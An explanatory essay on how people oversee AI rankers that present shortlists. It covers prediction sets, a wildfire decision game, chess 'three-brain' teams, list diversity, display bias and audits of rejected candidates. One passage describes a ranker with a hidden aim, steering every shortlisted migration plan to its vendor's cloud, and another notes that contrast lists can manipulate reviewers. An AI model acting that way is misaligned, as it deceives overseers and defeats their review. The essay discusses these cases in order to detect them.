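Finding the best list is computationally hard when there are many options, so De Toni and colleagues use a shortcut. For each k, they take the ranker's top k options and build a list from them one at a time, always adding the option that most improves the person's expected accuracy. Then they keep the best list found at any step. The method requires knowing how often people confuse each pair of options.

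In simulations based on real people's mistakes with the noisy photos, the new lists led to 87.4% accuracy on the noisiest photos, compared with 86.0% for the best conformal method. They brought no gain on the clearest photos. In other simulations, the new lists were two to three times less likely to show the right answer alongside the one people most often confuse with it. But no real people used these lists, and the simulated people made exactly the kinds of mistakes that the method assumes.

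The three-disease example is also worrying for oversight, because the list that maximises the doctor's average accuracy guarantees that every patient with disease A is misdiagnosed.

### A stronger AI and a weaker person fight a wildfire

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested lists of varying length on a series of linked decisions. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game in which a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile. The other burning tiles may ignite their neighbours, and each burns out after three steps if left alone. The round ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

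An AI trained on 150,000 simulated rounds scores every burning tile by how good it would be to put that tile out next. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers the player every tile whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best. The other burning tiles appear faded, and the player can't select them.

Suppose ε is 0.10. If the tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, the player chooses among three. If they score 1, 0.72, 0.40 and 0, she has to take the AI's choice. At ε = 0 the AI practically plays alone, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile. Because the scores are rescaled, they are always 1 and 0 when only two tiles are burning, so the AI decides when ε is low, even if it rates the two almost equally.

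Straitouri and colleagues look for the ε that gives the best results with real players. This isn't conformal prediction, and it has no coverage guarantee, because nobody knows which tile is really best. The system adds a small random amount to the score of every tile except the highest-scoring one, so that nearby values of ε give similar results. The search can therefore start by testing the middle of each half of the range. It drops any part that does clearly worse than the best part, splits the remaining parts in two, and tests each of these with more games.

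To check this search, Straitouri and colleagues had people play 400 games at each of about 40 settings, 16,000 in all, and then ran the search many times on the recorded results. It found the best setting, and it did better than a search that spread the same number of games evenly over the range. But the run they show in detail was allowed 30,000 games, more than people had played. Few organisations could run that many trials with their own reviewers.

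At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. These figures are based on the number of tiles that catch fire, with slightly less weight on later ones. So for every 50 tiles that people lost on their own, the AI alone lost roughly 36, and players with the AI's help lost roughly 35.

The gain over the AI is small and probably slightly overstated, because Straitouri and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results. However, several settings beat the AI, and the difference was statistically significant at the best ones.

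### Why the players could help

This is surprising, because in Donahue's ranking model a reviewer can barely improve on a much better ranker. But that model uses lists of the same length for every case. In the wildfire game, players got a choice only when the AI rated the best tiles about equally. They couldn't override it when it rated one tile clearly above the rest, which is when a weaker player's override would have done the most damage.

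Suppose the AI has a clear favourite in 80 of 100 steps and is right in 97% of those, but in only 62% of the 20 close calls. Alone, it is right in 90 steps. A player who decides only the close calls and is right in 70% of them raises this to 91.6, even if she would have done far worse than the AI on the other 80. In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, people similarly did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident.

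Varying the number of options with the ranker's uncertainty works only if the person is better than the AI at the close calls. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people barely beat the AI on the questions where it was least confident. Low confidence may just mean that a question is hard for everyone.

Donahue's model also counts choosing the second-best option as a failure, whereas in the game, putting out the second-best tile usually does little harm, especially when the AI rates it almost as highly as the best. Each round also has many steps, so small improvements can add up. Straitouri and colleagues didn't establish which of these reasons mattered, and they call for more research. Having a computer pick tiles at random from the same lists would have helped show how much of the result was due to the players' judgement.

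They call the game a "toy" and caution that the result may not generalise. The result does show that a weaker person *can* improve on a stronger AI without having to know when to trust it. Searching for the best setting also protects against making things worse on average, because the search includes settings where the AI or the person decides almost alone.

But the game leaves out most of what makes oversight difficult. The player can see the whole forest, the AI shares her goal, and no tile has a hidden flaw that destroys everything. The players improved the average score of a well-meaning AI. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed if the AI had offered them only bad choices.

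### How people read a prediction set

The wildfire system doesn't need a theory of how people choose, since it tests settings on them directly. Designers who rely on a coverage guarantee usually make assumptions about how people choose, and Hullman and colleagues argue that these assumptions have little basis. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh how likely each disease is against the harm of a mistake. She can't do this with a prediction set, because it doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so it isn't clear what using it well would mean.

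People seem to use such sets in different ways. In research that Hullman and colleagues review, some participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others looked at the set first and considered only the answers in it. Some clinicians said they would use a set to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, without trying to settle on one diagnosis.

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. The system then shows her a set containing only B and C, with a stated coverage of 95%. She might divide the 95% between B and C in the ratio of her earlier beliefs, which gives 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. But this treats the average coverage of 95% as if it applied to this patient. To update correctly, she would need to know how often each disease is present when the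 system shows exactly this set.

The answer is clearer for a doctor who wants to limit the worst case. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that she should choose the action whose worst outcome, across all the diseases in the set, is least harmful. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, she should send the patient to a specialist even if psoriasis is more likely. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) also looks for the best action when the coverage guarantee is all one knows, and for the sets that best support it. So when a list contains possible facts instead of possible actions, it may be wrong to ask the reviewer to pick one.

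Hullman and colleagues also note that prediction sets have helped only a little in experiments. In one image-labelling study, the sets helped most on unusual images, and even there they improved accuracy by only four points over a fixed list with the model's scores.

Their most important objection is that the reviewer may have information the ranker lacks. The ranker's probabilities, and so the coverage guarantee, don't reflect that information. If the head of IT knows that the contractor in the top plan is about to go bankrupt, the stated 80% is wrong from her point of view. This kind of knowledge is a main reason to have a human reviewer, but she can't always use it if she has to choose from the list.

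### Whether the reviewer may leave the list

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with the noisy photos. Under their *strict* rule, people had to choose an answer from the list. Under the *lenient* rule, they could also click "Other" and choose any of the remaining answers. People did better under the strict rule at every threshold that gave competitive results.

An example helps explain this. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lists lack the right answer, and that a person who may choose from outside the list finds it in 20 of those cases. She loses that gain if she wrongly leaves just 20 of the other 950 lists, or about 2%, when she would otherwise have chosen correctly. The lenient rule therefore helps only if people are very good at recognising a bad list.

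Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the strict rule's higher accuracy by noting that, under the lenient rule, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. This comparison is a bit unfair to the lenient rule, because some of those wrong answers must have been on the list too, and the strict rule wouldn't have prevented them. The higher accuracy itself is better evidence for the strict rule than this explanation is.

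In Cresswell's experiment, people were also free to choose an answer outside the list. When the length of the list varied, they chose from it about as often as it contained the right answer. For objects, for example, they did so 95% of the time when the stated coverage was 94%. These similar rates don't establish that people judged well, because they could have left lists that contained the right answer and chosen from lists that didn't.

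So if the hospital wants the highest average accuracy, it has a reason to use the strict rule. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend the rule by comparing it to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. But a system that blocks a few dangerous actions leaves the pilot with many others, including most of those that could save the plane. A strict finalist list instead blocks 1,020 of the 1,024 plans, even if the head of IT can see that the remaining four will all lose records.

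The photo experiment also couldn't measure the downside of this, because every photo had a right answer among the 16 and every mistake counted the same. For example, calling a bear a dog was no worse than calling a knife a bottle.

A refusal option differs from both rules. Under the lenient rule, the reviewer's own answer replaces the ranker's, so her mistakes take effect immediately. A refusal only sends the case back, so a mistaken one delays the migration but doesn't cause a bad one.

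Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 lists are bad, this time because they contain no acceptable plan. Under the strict rule, the hospital group carries out 50 bad plans. If reviewers can refuse a list, and they refuse 60% of the bad ones (about what witnesses managed with nine-photo lineups) and 5% of the good ones, they prevent 30 bad migrations and cause about 48 unnecessary delays. Allowing refusals is worth it if a bad migration does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a delay, and one that loses patient records surely does far more than that.

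Neither the photo experiment nor the wildfire game tested a refusal option, so these percentages are guesses. Reviewers might refuse lists because they are tired, or rarely refuse because the ranker is usually right.

The option to refuse matters most when the list has one plan, because without it the reviewer has nothing to decide. Lists that vary in length often have only one plan, since the ranker shows just one when it is confident, even if it is wrong. In the example at the start, the ranker's first choice isn't the best plan in 10% of routine moves. Adding a second plan to every routine list would reduce the share of routine moves that get the best plan from 90.0% to 86.4%. Letting the reviewer refuse a single plan gives her a way to stop a bad one without lengthening the list.

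Conformal prediction also offers a simple way to respond to a refusal: raising the coverage target, which adds plans to the list without removing any. With the nine past moves, going from 80% to 90% changes the threshold from the eighth score to the ninth, so the list includes every plan with a probability of at least 0.07. A reviewer who refused the single plan for the first new move would then also see the plan that the ranker gave 10%. The 90% doesn't apply to refused lists in particular, though, because the moves behind them are likely to be harder than average.

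A longer list may not help if the reviewer knows of an option that the ranker has overlooked. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead has the person and the AI build the prediction set together. The head of IT could, for instance, add her own plan before she sees the ranker's list. This would make use of what only she knows, and she would have to compare her plan with the alternatives before acting on it.

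Some decisions can't wait for a second list. A wildfire keeps spreading while the reviewer thinks, and it keeps spreading if the reviewer refuses to choose a tile. For such tasks, the designers have to decide in advance what the system does after a refusal, and it should take the safest available action rather than the ranker's first choice. The hospital can usually postpone its decision, since the records can stay on the old servers for another day.

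## Choosing which candidates to show and how to show them

A list of four plans gives the head of IT a real choice only if the plans differ in ways that matter to the hospital. The ranker's top four could be one plan with four starting times. In *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, the mathematician Ingo Althöfer calls such near-copies "micro mutations". His example is a buyer whose options are a red Ferrari and a red Ferrari with an ashtray. Near-copies are common because a small change to an excellent plan usually produces another excellent plan, which outscores every plan that takes a different approach.

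If all the options are bad, choosing the best one still means choosing a bad one. Alexis Tsoukiàs, who studies decision support, finds it strange that research on decisions focuses on how to choose an option and largely ignores where the options come from.

### Choosing between two chess programs

From 1985 to 1997, Althöfer tested whether a person who could only choose between computers' moves would play better chess than the computers. He called the team *3-Hirn*, German for "three-brain". Two different programs each proposed a move, and Althöfer himself always chose which one to play. When both proposed the same move, which happened about 60% of the time, he had to play it.

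In his first report, *The "Dreihirn"* (1985), Althöfer compares the person to a jury that picks one of several architects' designs for a football stadium. He used two weak programs, partly because they worked very differently and would often disagree. The team won 7 of its 20 games against club players and lost 13. In the last game, choosing from a list failed in both possible ways. At move 25, coverage failed because neither program proposed the move that would have won at once. At move 28, selection failed because Althöfer picked a move that allowed a winning queen sacrifice, when the other program's move would have kept the game open.

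In *AEGON NEWS*, the chess programmer Chris Whittington lists the team's results as the programs improved. On the chess rating scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

| Year | Games | Ratings of the two programs | Rating of 3-Hirn | Gain over the stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 20 | 1500, 1500 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 20 | 1800, 1800 | 2100 | 300 |
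| 1989 | 8 | 1960, 2090 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 25 | 2230, 2260 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 6 | 2250, 2260 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 6 | 2230, 2260 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 8 | 2450, 2390 | 2525 | 75 |

Althöfer's rating stayed around 1900 to 1950 throughout. In 1985 the team was about 200 points weaker than he was alone, because he could only choose between the moves of two much weaker players. From 1987 on, the team was stronger than each of its three members, which is full complementarity.

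The gains average about 200 points, the figure Althöfer also gives in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* (2015). Whittington warns that the samples are small, and a rating based on eight games can easily be off by 100 points. But the gain appeared against many opponents, and it doesn't seem to come simply from mixing two programs. In 1988 Althöfer flipped a coin to choose between two programs' moves, and this team scored 8–8 against one of the programs and 8.5–7.5 against the other.

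His explanation is that the programs of the time calculated precisely but couldn't plan, while people can plan but sometimes blunder. Someone who chooses only from the programs' moves can pursue a plan with hardly any risk of a blunder. He also preferred complicated positions against people, who were likely to make mistakes in them, and quiet positions against computers, because planning matters most there.

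This contribution has probably disappeared, because programs now play far better than any person, even in quiet positions. The smallest gain in the table came in 1995, when the programs were strongest, although one short match can't establish a trend. In *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*, members of a chess forum planned to vote between the two best moves of Stockfish, a program they rated at about 3180. They estimated the team's rating by adding Althöfer's 200 points, which assumes that people can find as much to correct in a program rated 3180 as in one rated 2260. The voters could also consult other programs, so even a win would have been weak evidence about human judgement.

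### Why two programs gave better choices than one

Althöfer also tried choosing between the two best moves from a single program, Fritz. He beat the grandmaster Gennady Timoshchenko 4.5–3.5 this way in 1996, so a list from one program can work. But the two moves were often rather similar.

In a third version, *List-3-Hirn*, two programs each listed several good moves, typically three, and he chose from both lists. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat Arthur Yusupov, then Germany's top player, 5–3. They played shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a random arrangement, so memorised openings help little. The result is impressive for a club player, but it doesn't prove that the team was stronger than Yusupov. If two sides were equally strong and drew half their games, each would win by at least 5–3 about 23% of the time.

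In a forum post, *Re: Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* (1999), Althöfer calls teams that use lists from several programs "much stronger" than those that use one program's list. He bases this on experience, not measurement. List-3-Hirn also gave him more moves to choose from, which may explain part of the improvement.

Still, there are good reasons to believe him. Suppose a position has only one good move. Two competent programs will usually both propose it, and the person has to play it. A single program that must list two moves will add a bad one, and the person may pick it. Agreement between two programs thus shortens the list when a choice would be dangerous, much as a prediction set shrinks when the ranker is confident. When the programs disagree, each move on the list is one program's first choice.

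Asking one program for alternatives can also weaken its play. Fritz needed more time to find its two best moves than to find only the best one, and Althöfer agreed with another forum member that this could make Fritz miss good moves.

The hospital could copy 3-Hirn by having two different AI systems each put their best plan on the list. If both propose essentially the same plan, the head of IT can spend her time checking it for fatal flaws. Their agreement wouldn't prove the plan is safe, because two systems that learned from much the same documents may both misunderstand how the old database stores allergies.

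She also needs a refusal option, which Althöfer did without. He came to find it a relief that he couldn't overrule the programs, because he stopped looking for moves of his own and could concentrate on planning. But he adds that this role can waste the knowledge of a real expert, and that grandmasters use computers in much more sophisticated ways.

### When a ranker should disagree with the reviewer

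Two programs can help because they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song and colleagues prove that a ranker whose preferences differ from the reviewer's can serve her better than one that shares her preferences.

In their example, Alice is choosing among three driving routes, and only the best one has any value to her. She recognises it 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best route for it, but she never confuses it with the third-best. A map app that shared her preferences would show her the best two routes, and she would be right only 90% of the time. An app that preferred the third-best route to the second-best would show her the best and third-best, and she would be right every time.

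The example is a little too neat. Alice now always picks the same route, so her choice conveys no bits, and the app could just as well have shown her that route alone. The result is more interesting when the ranker makes mistakes too. Take the three migration plans from the ranking model again, where A is best for the hospital and C is worst, the list has two plans, and both judges have an accuracy of φ = 1. The table gives the results for rankers with different preferences:

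| Ranker's preferences | She picks A | She picks B | She picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker, she sees all three | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| A, B, C (same as hers) | 69.3% | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| A, C, B | 74.0% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| B, A, C | 56.2% | 35.8% | 8.0% |

A ranker that wrongly prefers plan C to plan B usually shows A next to C, and the person choosing can tell those two apart more easily than A and B. She finds the best plan 74.0% of the time with this ranker, compared with 69.3% with one that shares her preferences.

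Song and colleagues prove the general rule by swapping two items in the ranker's preferences, so that the better one ranks lower. The reviewer then picks the better one less often and every other item at least as often, because the other items more often appear next to a weaker rival. The swap can only help if the two items are equally worthless to her, and it can only hurt if one is her favourite and the other is worth less to her. When only the best item has value to her, the ideal ranker puts it first and the others in reverse order, from worst to second-best.

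The trick therefore fails completely when the ranker disagrees about the best plan, as in the last row of the table. It also fails when the second-best plan is nearly as good as the best, because losing a good alternative then does more harm than the confusion did. In the three-plan example, disagreement about B and C helps only if B's value is less than about 42% of the way from C's to A's. The trick can also fail when the reviewer is a very poor judge, because she will often pick the bad plan the ranker included for contrast.

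For the hospital, the last column of the table matters most. The ranker that prefers C to B raises the head of IT's chance of ending up with the worst plan from 6.2% to 12.8%. If C would lose patient records, no gain in finding A is likely to make up for that.

A list designed for contrast is also a good way to manipulate a reviewer. A ranker can steer the choice toward one plan by listing it with three hopeless ones. So the hospital shouldn't add bad plans on purpose, but it can avoid listing two plans that the head of IT can't tell apart.

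Song and colleagues also look at lists that serve people with different preferences. If each person values only their own favourite, a list of everyone's favourites makes each of them more likely to find it than the whole pool would, as long as the list is shorter than the pool. The hospital's list might therefore include the plan the nurses would like best, the cheapest plan and the one with the least downtime. Serving everyone is harder when people also value options other than their favourite. In simulations based on real people's rankings of five kinds of sushi, no single menu of three suited everyone once people were good at recognising what they liked.

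### Building a varied list

*Penalty Methods* (Sameith, 2005) studies a simple way to avoid near-copies. The computer finds the best solution, adds a penalty to every part of it, and searches again. Solutions that reuse many of the same parts now score worse, so the second search tends to find something different.

Suppose the best route to a town is 30 km long, and another route is 32 km long and shares the last 10 km with it. If the computer adds 20% to the length of every road on the best route, that route counts as 36 km, but the other counts as only 34 km because the increase applies to just 10 km of it. The computer therefore lists the 32 km route as the alternative.

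Choosing more varied candidates can lower their average quality. Suppose the two best routes are 30 km and 32 km long but share a road, so one accident could block both. A third route, 34 km long, shares no road with the 32 km one. Showing the 32 km and 34 km routes avoids the overlap, but it raises the average length from 31 km to 33 km and leaves out the best route. Sameith shows that a larger penalty for overlap never increases the overlap and never improves the routes chosen.

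Going further down the ranking is a poor way to find candidates that differ from each other. In one of Sameith's examples, a grid of 100 by 100 junctions, the 100,000th shortest route was less than 1% longer than the shortest, and some routes that far down were still almost identical to it.

Sameith also measured how much variety helps when conditions change. On grids of 25 by 25 junctions, the computer picked two routes in advance. Each stretch of road then had a 10% chance of a delay, which multiplied its travel time by a random factor between 1 and 32, and the traveller took whichever route was now faster. Compared with always taking the original best route, this cut the average travel time by 18% when the second route came from the penalty method. When the second route came from further down the ranking, the reduction was at most 11%, reached with roughly the 30,000th shortest route.

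The simulated travellers always knew which route was faster, so real reviewers would gain less. The best results came from a penalty of about 35% on the roads in the first route. A much smaller penalty made the routes too similar, and a much larger one made the second route too slow to be useful.

The hospital can do something similar with its plans, by taking points off for each important feature that a plan shares with one already on the list. In this invented example, plan 1 is on the list and each shared feature costs three points:

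| Plan | Score | Software that converts the database | How the wards move | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | X | All at once | Already listed |
| 2 | 93 | X | All at once | 87 |
| 3 | 92 | X | One by one | 89 |
| 4 | 90 | Y | One by one | 90 |

Plan 4 takes the second place on the list, which lowers the list's average score from 93.5 to 92. But the hospital still has a usable plan if software X turns out to lose the allergy records. A list of the top three plans wouldn't have protected the hospital, because all three use X.

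Someone has to decide which features the system compares. If it compares the wording of the plans, it may treat two descriptions of the same plan as different plans. The penalty also can't create variety that the pool lacks. If all 1,024 plans use software X, the hospital has to ask for new ones.

### How order and scores change judgement

Even a well-chosen list can lead the reviewer to the wrong plan if the display favours it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested this with 149 people recruited online. Each participant saw a security-camera image of a robber and three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The faces came with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random.

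Participants rated how similar each face was to the robber's on a scale from 1 to 7, then picked the robber or answered "none of them".

| Score shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, but the picks didn't. This is more reassuring than the ratings alone, but it doesn't prove that scores are harmless. Only 110 people picked a face, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. The score of 98 also always came first and the score of 84 last, so we can't separate the scores' effect on the ratings from the effect of the order.

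More worryingly, 74% of participants picked one of the three faces, even though "None of them" was on the screen. The researchers had found the faces by searching the internet for lookalikes, so all three people were presumably innocent. The lookalikes weren't very close, since their average ratings were around or below the middle of the scale.

In a second task, the faces came with a short piece of background information instead of a score. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes before, one had been in prison at the time of this crime and so couldn't have done it, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Again the information was random. This time it did affect the picks. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the criminal record, 26% chose the man in prison, and 23% chose the Coast Guard veteran.

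A story may influence people more than a number does. But the two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were white in the task with scores and Black in the task with stories, and most participants were white. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. For the hospital, the equivalent of the criminal record might be a note that a plan comes from the company that handled the last migration. It's better to leave such a note out if it isn't relevant to the plan's quality.

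Order also influences professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study by Dror and colleagues with fingerprint examiners, who normally get a list of similar prints in the order in which a computer ranks them. The researchers shuffled the lists without telling the examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one, apparently because they assumed the computer had ranked it highest.

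### What the remedies throw away

Shuffling the list, which some fingerprint experts recommend, stops the reviewer from systematically favouring the ranker's first choice. But if she favours whichever plan is at the top, she will now favour a random one.

Shuffling also discards the information in the ranker's order, which can be very useful. Suppose the head of IT has time to read only the first two of the four plans. With the coverage figures from the earlier fixed-list example, she reads the best plan in 76% of cases if the list is in the ranker's order, but in only 44% if the hospital shuffles it.

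Shuffling the list also makes a careless reviewer do worse. Suppose the head of IT finds the best plan 73% of the time when she reviews the list carefully, but in one case out of five she clicks on the first plan without reading the others. With a ranked list she still gets the best plan about 70% of the time, because the ranker's first choice is usually good, but with a shuffled list she gets it only 63% of the time.

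But her carelessness is detectable only when the list is shuffled. If she then picks the top plan much more than a quarter of the time, she isn't judging the plans properly. The hospital could therefore shuffle the list when it wants an independent judgement and she has time to read every plan, and otherwise rank the plans and tell her the list is ranked.

If the scores are hidden, though, a reviewer can't tell a list scored 94, 93, 92 and 60 from one scored 41, 40, 39 and 38. The first set of scores suggests that the fourth plan isn't worth reading, and the second suggests that she should refuse the whole list. A reasonable compromise is to hide the individual scores but display a warning when even the best one is low. The warning helps her decide whether to refuse without favouring any of the plans. It is only as reliable as the scores, so no warning will appear if the ranker is wrong about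 software X and gives a bad plan a high score.

Even together, these two remedies didn't keep Shi and colleagues' raters from repeating the model's mistakes.

A third remedy is to have the reviewer judge before she sees the ranking. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores until she has recorded a decision, then letting her change it as long as the system documents the change. She still gets all the ranker's information in the end. This takes more of her time, because she can't use the ranking to decide what to read first. She may also stick to her first choice and give the ranking too little weight.

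This method may not prevent anchoring, but it lets the hospital detect it. The hospital can count how often she switches to the ranker's top-scored option and, once the results are in, how often switching was right. If seeing the scores mostly leads her to abandon good choices, the hospital can stop showing them. A single hospital will never have enough cases to tell whether the scores help, but a hospital group with hundreds of migrations could find out within a year or two.

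Her first judgement isn't fully independent either, because she already knows that the ranker rated every plan on the list highly. Stewart and Kukucka recommend having a second qualified person check the decision without knowing what the first person decided. This guards against the first person's mistakes, but not against gaps in a list that both of them see.

The hospital could also show her the plans in pairs. She then has to weigh both plans each time instead of stopping at the first good one, and the system can vary which plan appears on the left. But these comparisons don't establish whether even the winning plan is good enough.

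The order of the pairs can also favour some plans over others. Suppose the best plan beats any other 90% of the time. If the winner of each comparison stays on to meet the next plan, four plans take three comparisons. The best plan is chosen 73% of the time if it starts in the first pair, because it has to win all three, but 90% of the time if it enters last, because it has to win only one. Two semi-finals and a final also take three comparisons, but this format is fairer because every plan has to win twice, and the best one is chosen 81% of the time wherever it starts.

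For faces, Stewart and Kukucka recommend nearly the opposite, showing the candidates one at a time so that people don't just pick the one that looks most like the robber. This gives up the comparison between candidates, which is a small loss for faces but a bigger one for migration plans. The head of IT could first check each plan by itself against the hospital's minimum requirements, and then compare the ones that pass.

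People also need to believe that "none of these" can be the right answer. Stewart and Kukucka advise reminding users that the right person may not be on the list. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as people who died before the crime, so that some wrong picks can be recognised as wrong. The hospital could likewise include a plan with a known fatal flaw. This plan would take up a place on the list, and in the earlier example, showing three real plans instead of four would reduce coverage from 88% to 84%. The hospital must also make sure that nobody can carry out the planted plan by accident.

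The effort of answering can also push the reviewer towards one answer. Althöfer describes software that Germany's railway company was introducing around 2000, which proposed decisions to station managers, such as not holding a train for a late connection. Managers could overrule it, but then had to type an explanation. Written reasons help people check decisions later, but requiring them only for disagreement gives a busy manager a reason to agree. The hospital should ask the head of IT for a sentence of explanation whether she accepts the ranker's favourite, picks another plan or refuses the list.

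Finally, Althöfer argues that several options need a different layout from a single one, with the relevant differences marked. For migration plans, this could be a table with a row for each feature and a column for each plan, so the head of IT doesn't have to search four long documents for differences. But if all four plans use software X, a table that shows only differences will omit the flaw that would lose the allergy records. The table should therefore start with what the plans share, and she should check that part first, because choosing among the four can't fix a flaw they all have.

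## Checking what the ranking removed

A clear layout helps the head of IT compare four plans, but she still can't see the other 1,020. If the ranker cut a better plan, nothing on her screen will look wrong, so she won't know to correct it. Somebody has to check the rejected plans from time to time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at many cases together and then retrain or redesign the system. The head of IT is doing real-time oversight when she chooses from the finalists. Somebody else can check the rejected plans, which is systemic oversight.

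### How good candidates get cut

Random mistakes by the ranker occasionally remove a good plan from the hospital's list, but a bias removes the same kind of good plan every time. If the ranker was trained on migrations run by large contractors, for example, it may give low scores to any plan that relies on the hospital's own staff.

A small bias does more damage when the list is short. Suppose two equally large groups of candidates are equally good, their scores follow a bell curve, and the ranker marks one group down by 0.3 standard deviations:

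| Share of the pool that gets through | Marked-down group's chance, relative to the other group's |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 4 in 1,024 | 41% |

A ranker that treats every group alike can still measure the wrong thing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* describes an audit of AI assistants that recommend places to eat and drink in two Balinese markets. In 2,208 answers, the assistants never mentioned 85.6% of the 4,776 venues. Having a website, listed prices and many reviews predicted whether a venue was mentioned, but its quality did not. The hospital's ranker may likewise reward plans with thorough paperwork and give no weight to whether nurses can find a patient's allergies on the first morning.

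Some rankers get worse as the pool grows. In the same paper's housing test, the models found the cheapest home 94% of the time among ten listings but 54% among eighty. Part of the drop is expected because chance alone gives worse results in a larger pool. If an answer names five homes, picking at random would include the cheapest one 50% of the time among ten and 6% among eighty. The models still did far better than chance, but with eighty listings, a renter who relied on the answer would have missed the cheapest home almost half the time.

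In the main test, which used 150 invented renters and real New York listings, only 1.8% of recommendations broke one of the renter's stated limits, so the renter would hardly have noticed a problem. Yet for 39.0% of recommendations, the same pool contained a home that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better home typically cost $900 a month less. Paying for a stronger model didn't help much, since three models whose prices differed by a factor of 45 overshot the lowest rents by almost the same amount. Ordinary software can sort eighty homes by price without error, so it makes sense to give the AI only the parts of the ranking that need judgement.

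The worst case for oversight is a ranker with an aim of its own. Suppose the hospital bought its ranker from a cloud company, and the ranker favours plans that move the records to that company's servers. If 5% of the 1,024 plans do this, that is about 51 plans. Narrowing the list to these uses 4.3 of the ranker's eight bits, leaving 3.7 for choosing the best four. The head of IT then sees four good plans that differ in many ways, but the records go to the cloud company whichever one she picks. She has no reason to refuse the list, because nothing is wrong with the plans on it.

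### Looking below the cut

An easy check is to add a random lower-ranked candidate to some of the lists. The hospital group could do this for one migration in ten, giving the random plan the fourth slot and hiding the scores and the ranker's order. If reviewers almost never pick the random plan, the ranker is probably removing plans they would have rejected anyway. If they pick it a quarter of the time, either the ranker is no better than chance or the reviewers are guessing.

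Giving the fourth place to a random plan in one list in ten lowers coverage over all migrations by only 0.4 points in the fixed-list example. However, the group needs to check a random plan for fatal flaws before carrying it out, since it may be much worse than the usual finalists. Plans from the bottom of the ranking may also be so poor that the group learns nothing from seeing them. The group could take half of its random plans from places 5 to 50 and half from the rest, and count the two halves separately.

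A second person can instead review a sample of the cut plans, which doesn't use up places on anyone's list. This person should see the cut plans mixed with some finalists, without knowing which are which, because people who know the ranker rejected a plan will look for reasons to agree. The group also has to decide in advance what counts as a wrongly cut plan, for instance one that the second person prefers to the weakest finalist.

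This check works fairly well even against the cloud company's ranker, provided that plans for its servers are no better or worse than others on average. A random sample of 60 cut plans would then include at least one better than the weakest finalist about 95% of the time, and at least one better than the best finalist about half the time. The second person must judge the plans by the hospital's standards, because the ranker scored every cut plan below the finalists.

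If the same company's AI also wrote the plans, all 1,024 might use that company's servers, and sampling the cut plans would reveal nothing. The hospital can test for this by adding to the pool an outside plan that experts consider excellent and seeing whether the ranker lists it. The earlier tests planted a plan on the finalist list, so they checked the reviewer rather than the ranker.

Planted cases can also come in pairs that differ in a single trait. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* used such pairs to test for discrimination by changing only a cue to the renter's identity and keeping the request and listings the same. Of 48 comparisons planned in advance, 47 showed no significant difference, and the exception slightly favoured the renter. So these models would have passed an audit for discrimination while recommending needlessly expensive homes to everyone. The result applies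 only to ranking a fixed set of listings, but earlier research found that AI models steered people of different races to different neighbourhoods in open-ended searches.

The hospital can also use the same paper's measure of needlessly bad recommendations. A computer searches the whole pool for plans that were cut even though they beat a finalist on every recorded feature, such as cost, downtime and staff hours. Nobody has to decide how much each feature matters. But the check misses anything the hospital doesn't record, and its results are hard to compare between pools. In the housing test, the share of recommendations beaten in this way ranged from 17.6% to 51.1%, depending mostly on how many suitable homes the pool contained.

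### How many cut candidates to check

Suppose the second person reviews m cut plans, chosen at random, and finds none that deserved a place. If a share p of the cut plans did deserve one, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)^m

The hospital wants the largest p for which a clean result would still happen at least 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The group can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/m:

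| Cut plans checked, none wrongly cut | True rate is below about | Wrongly cut plans that 1,020 could still contain | Reading time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 102 | 15 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 51 | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 150 hours |

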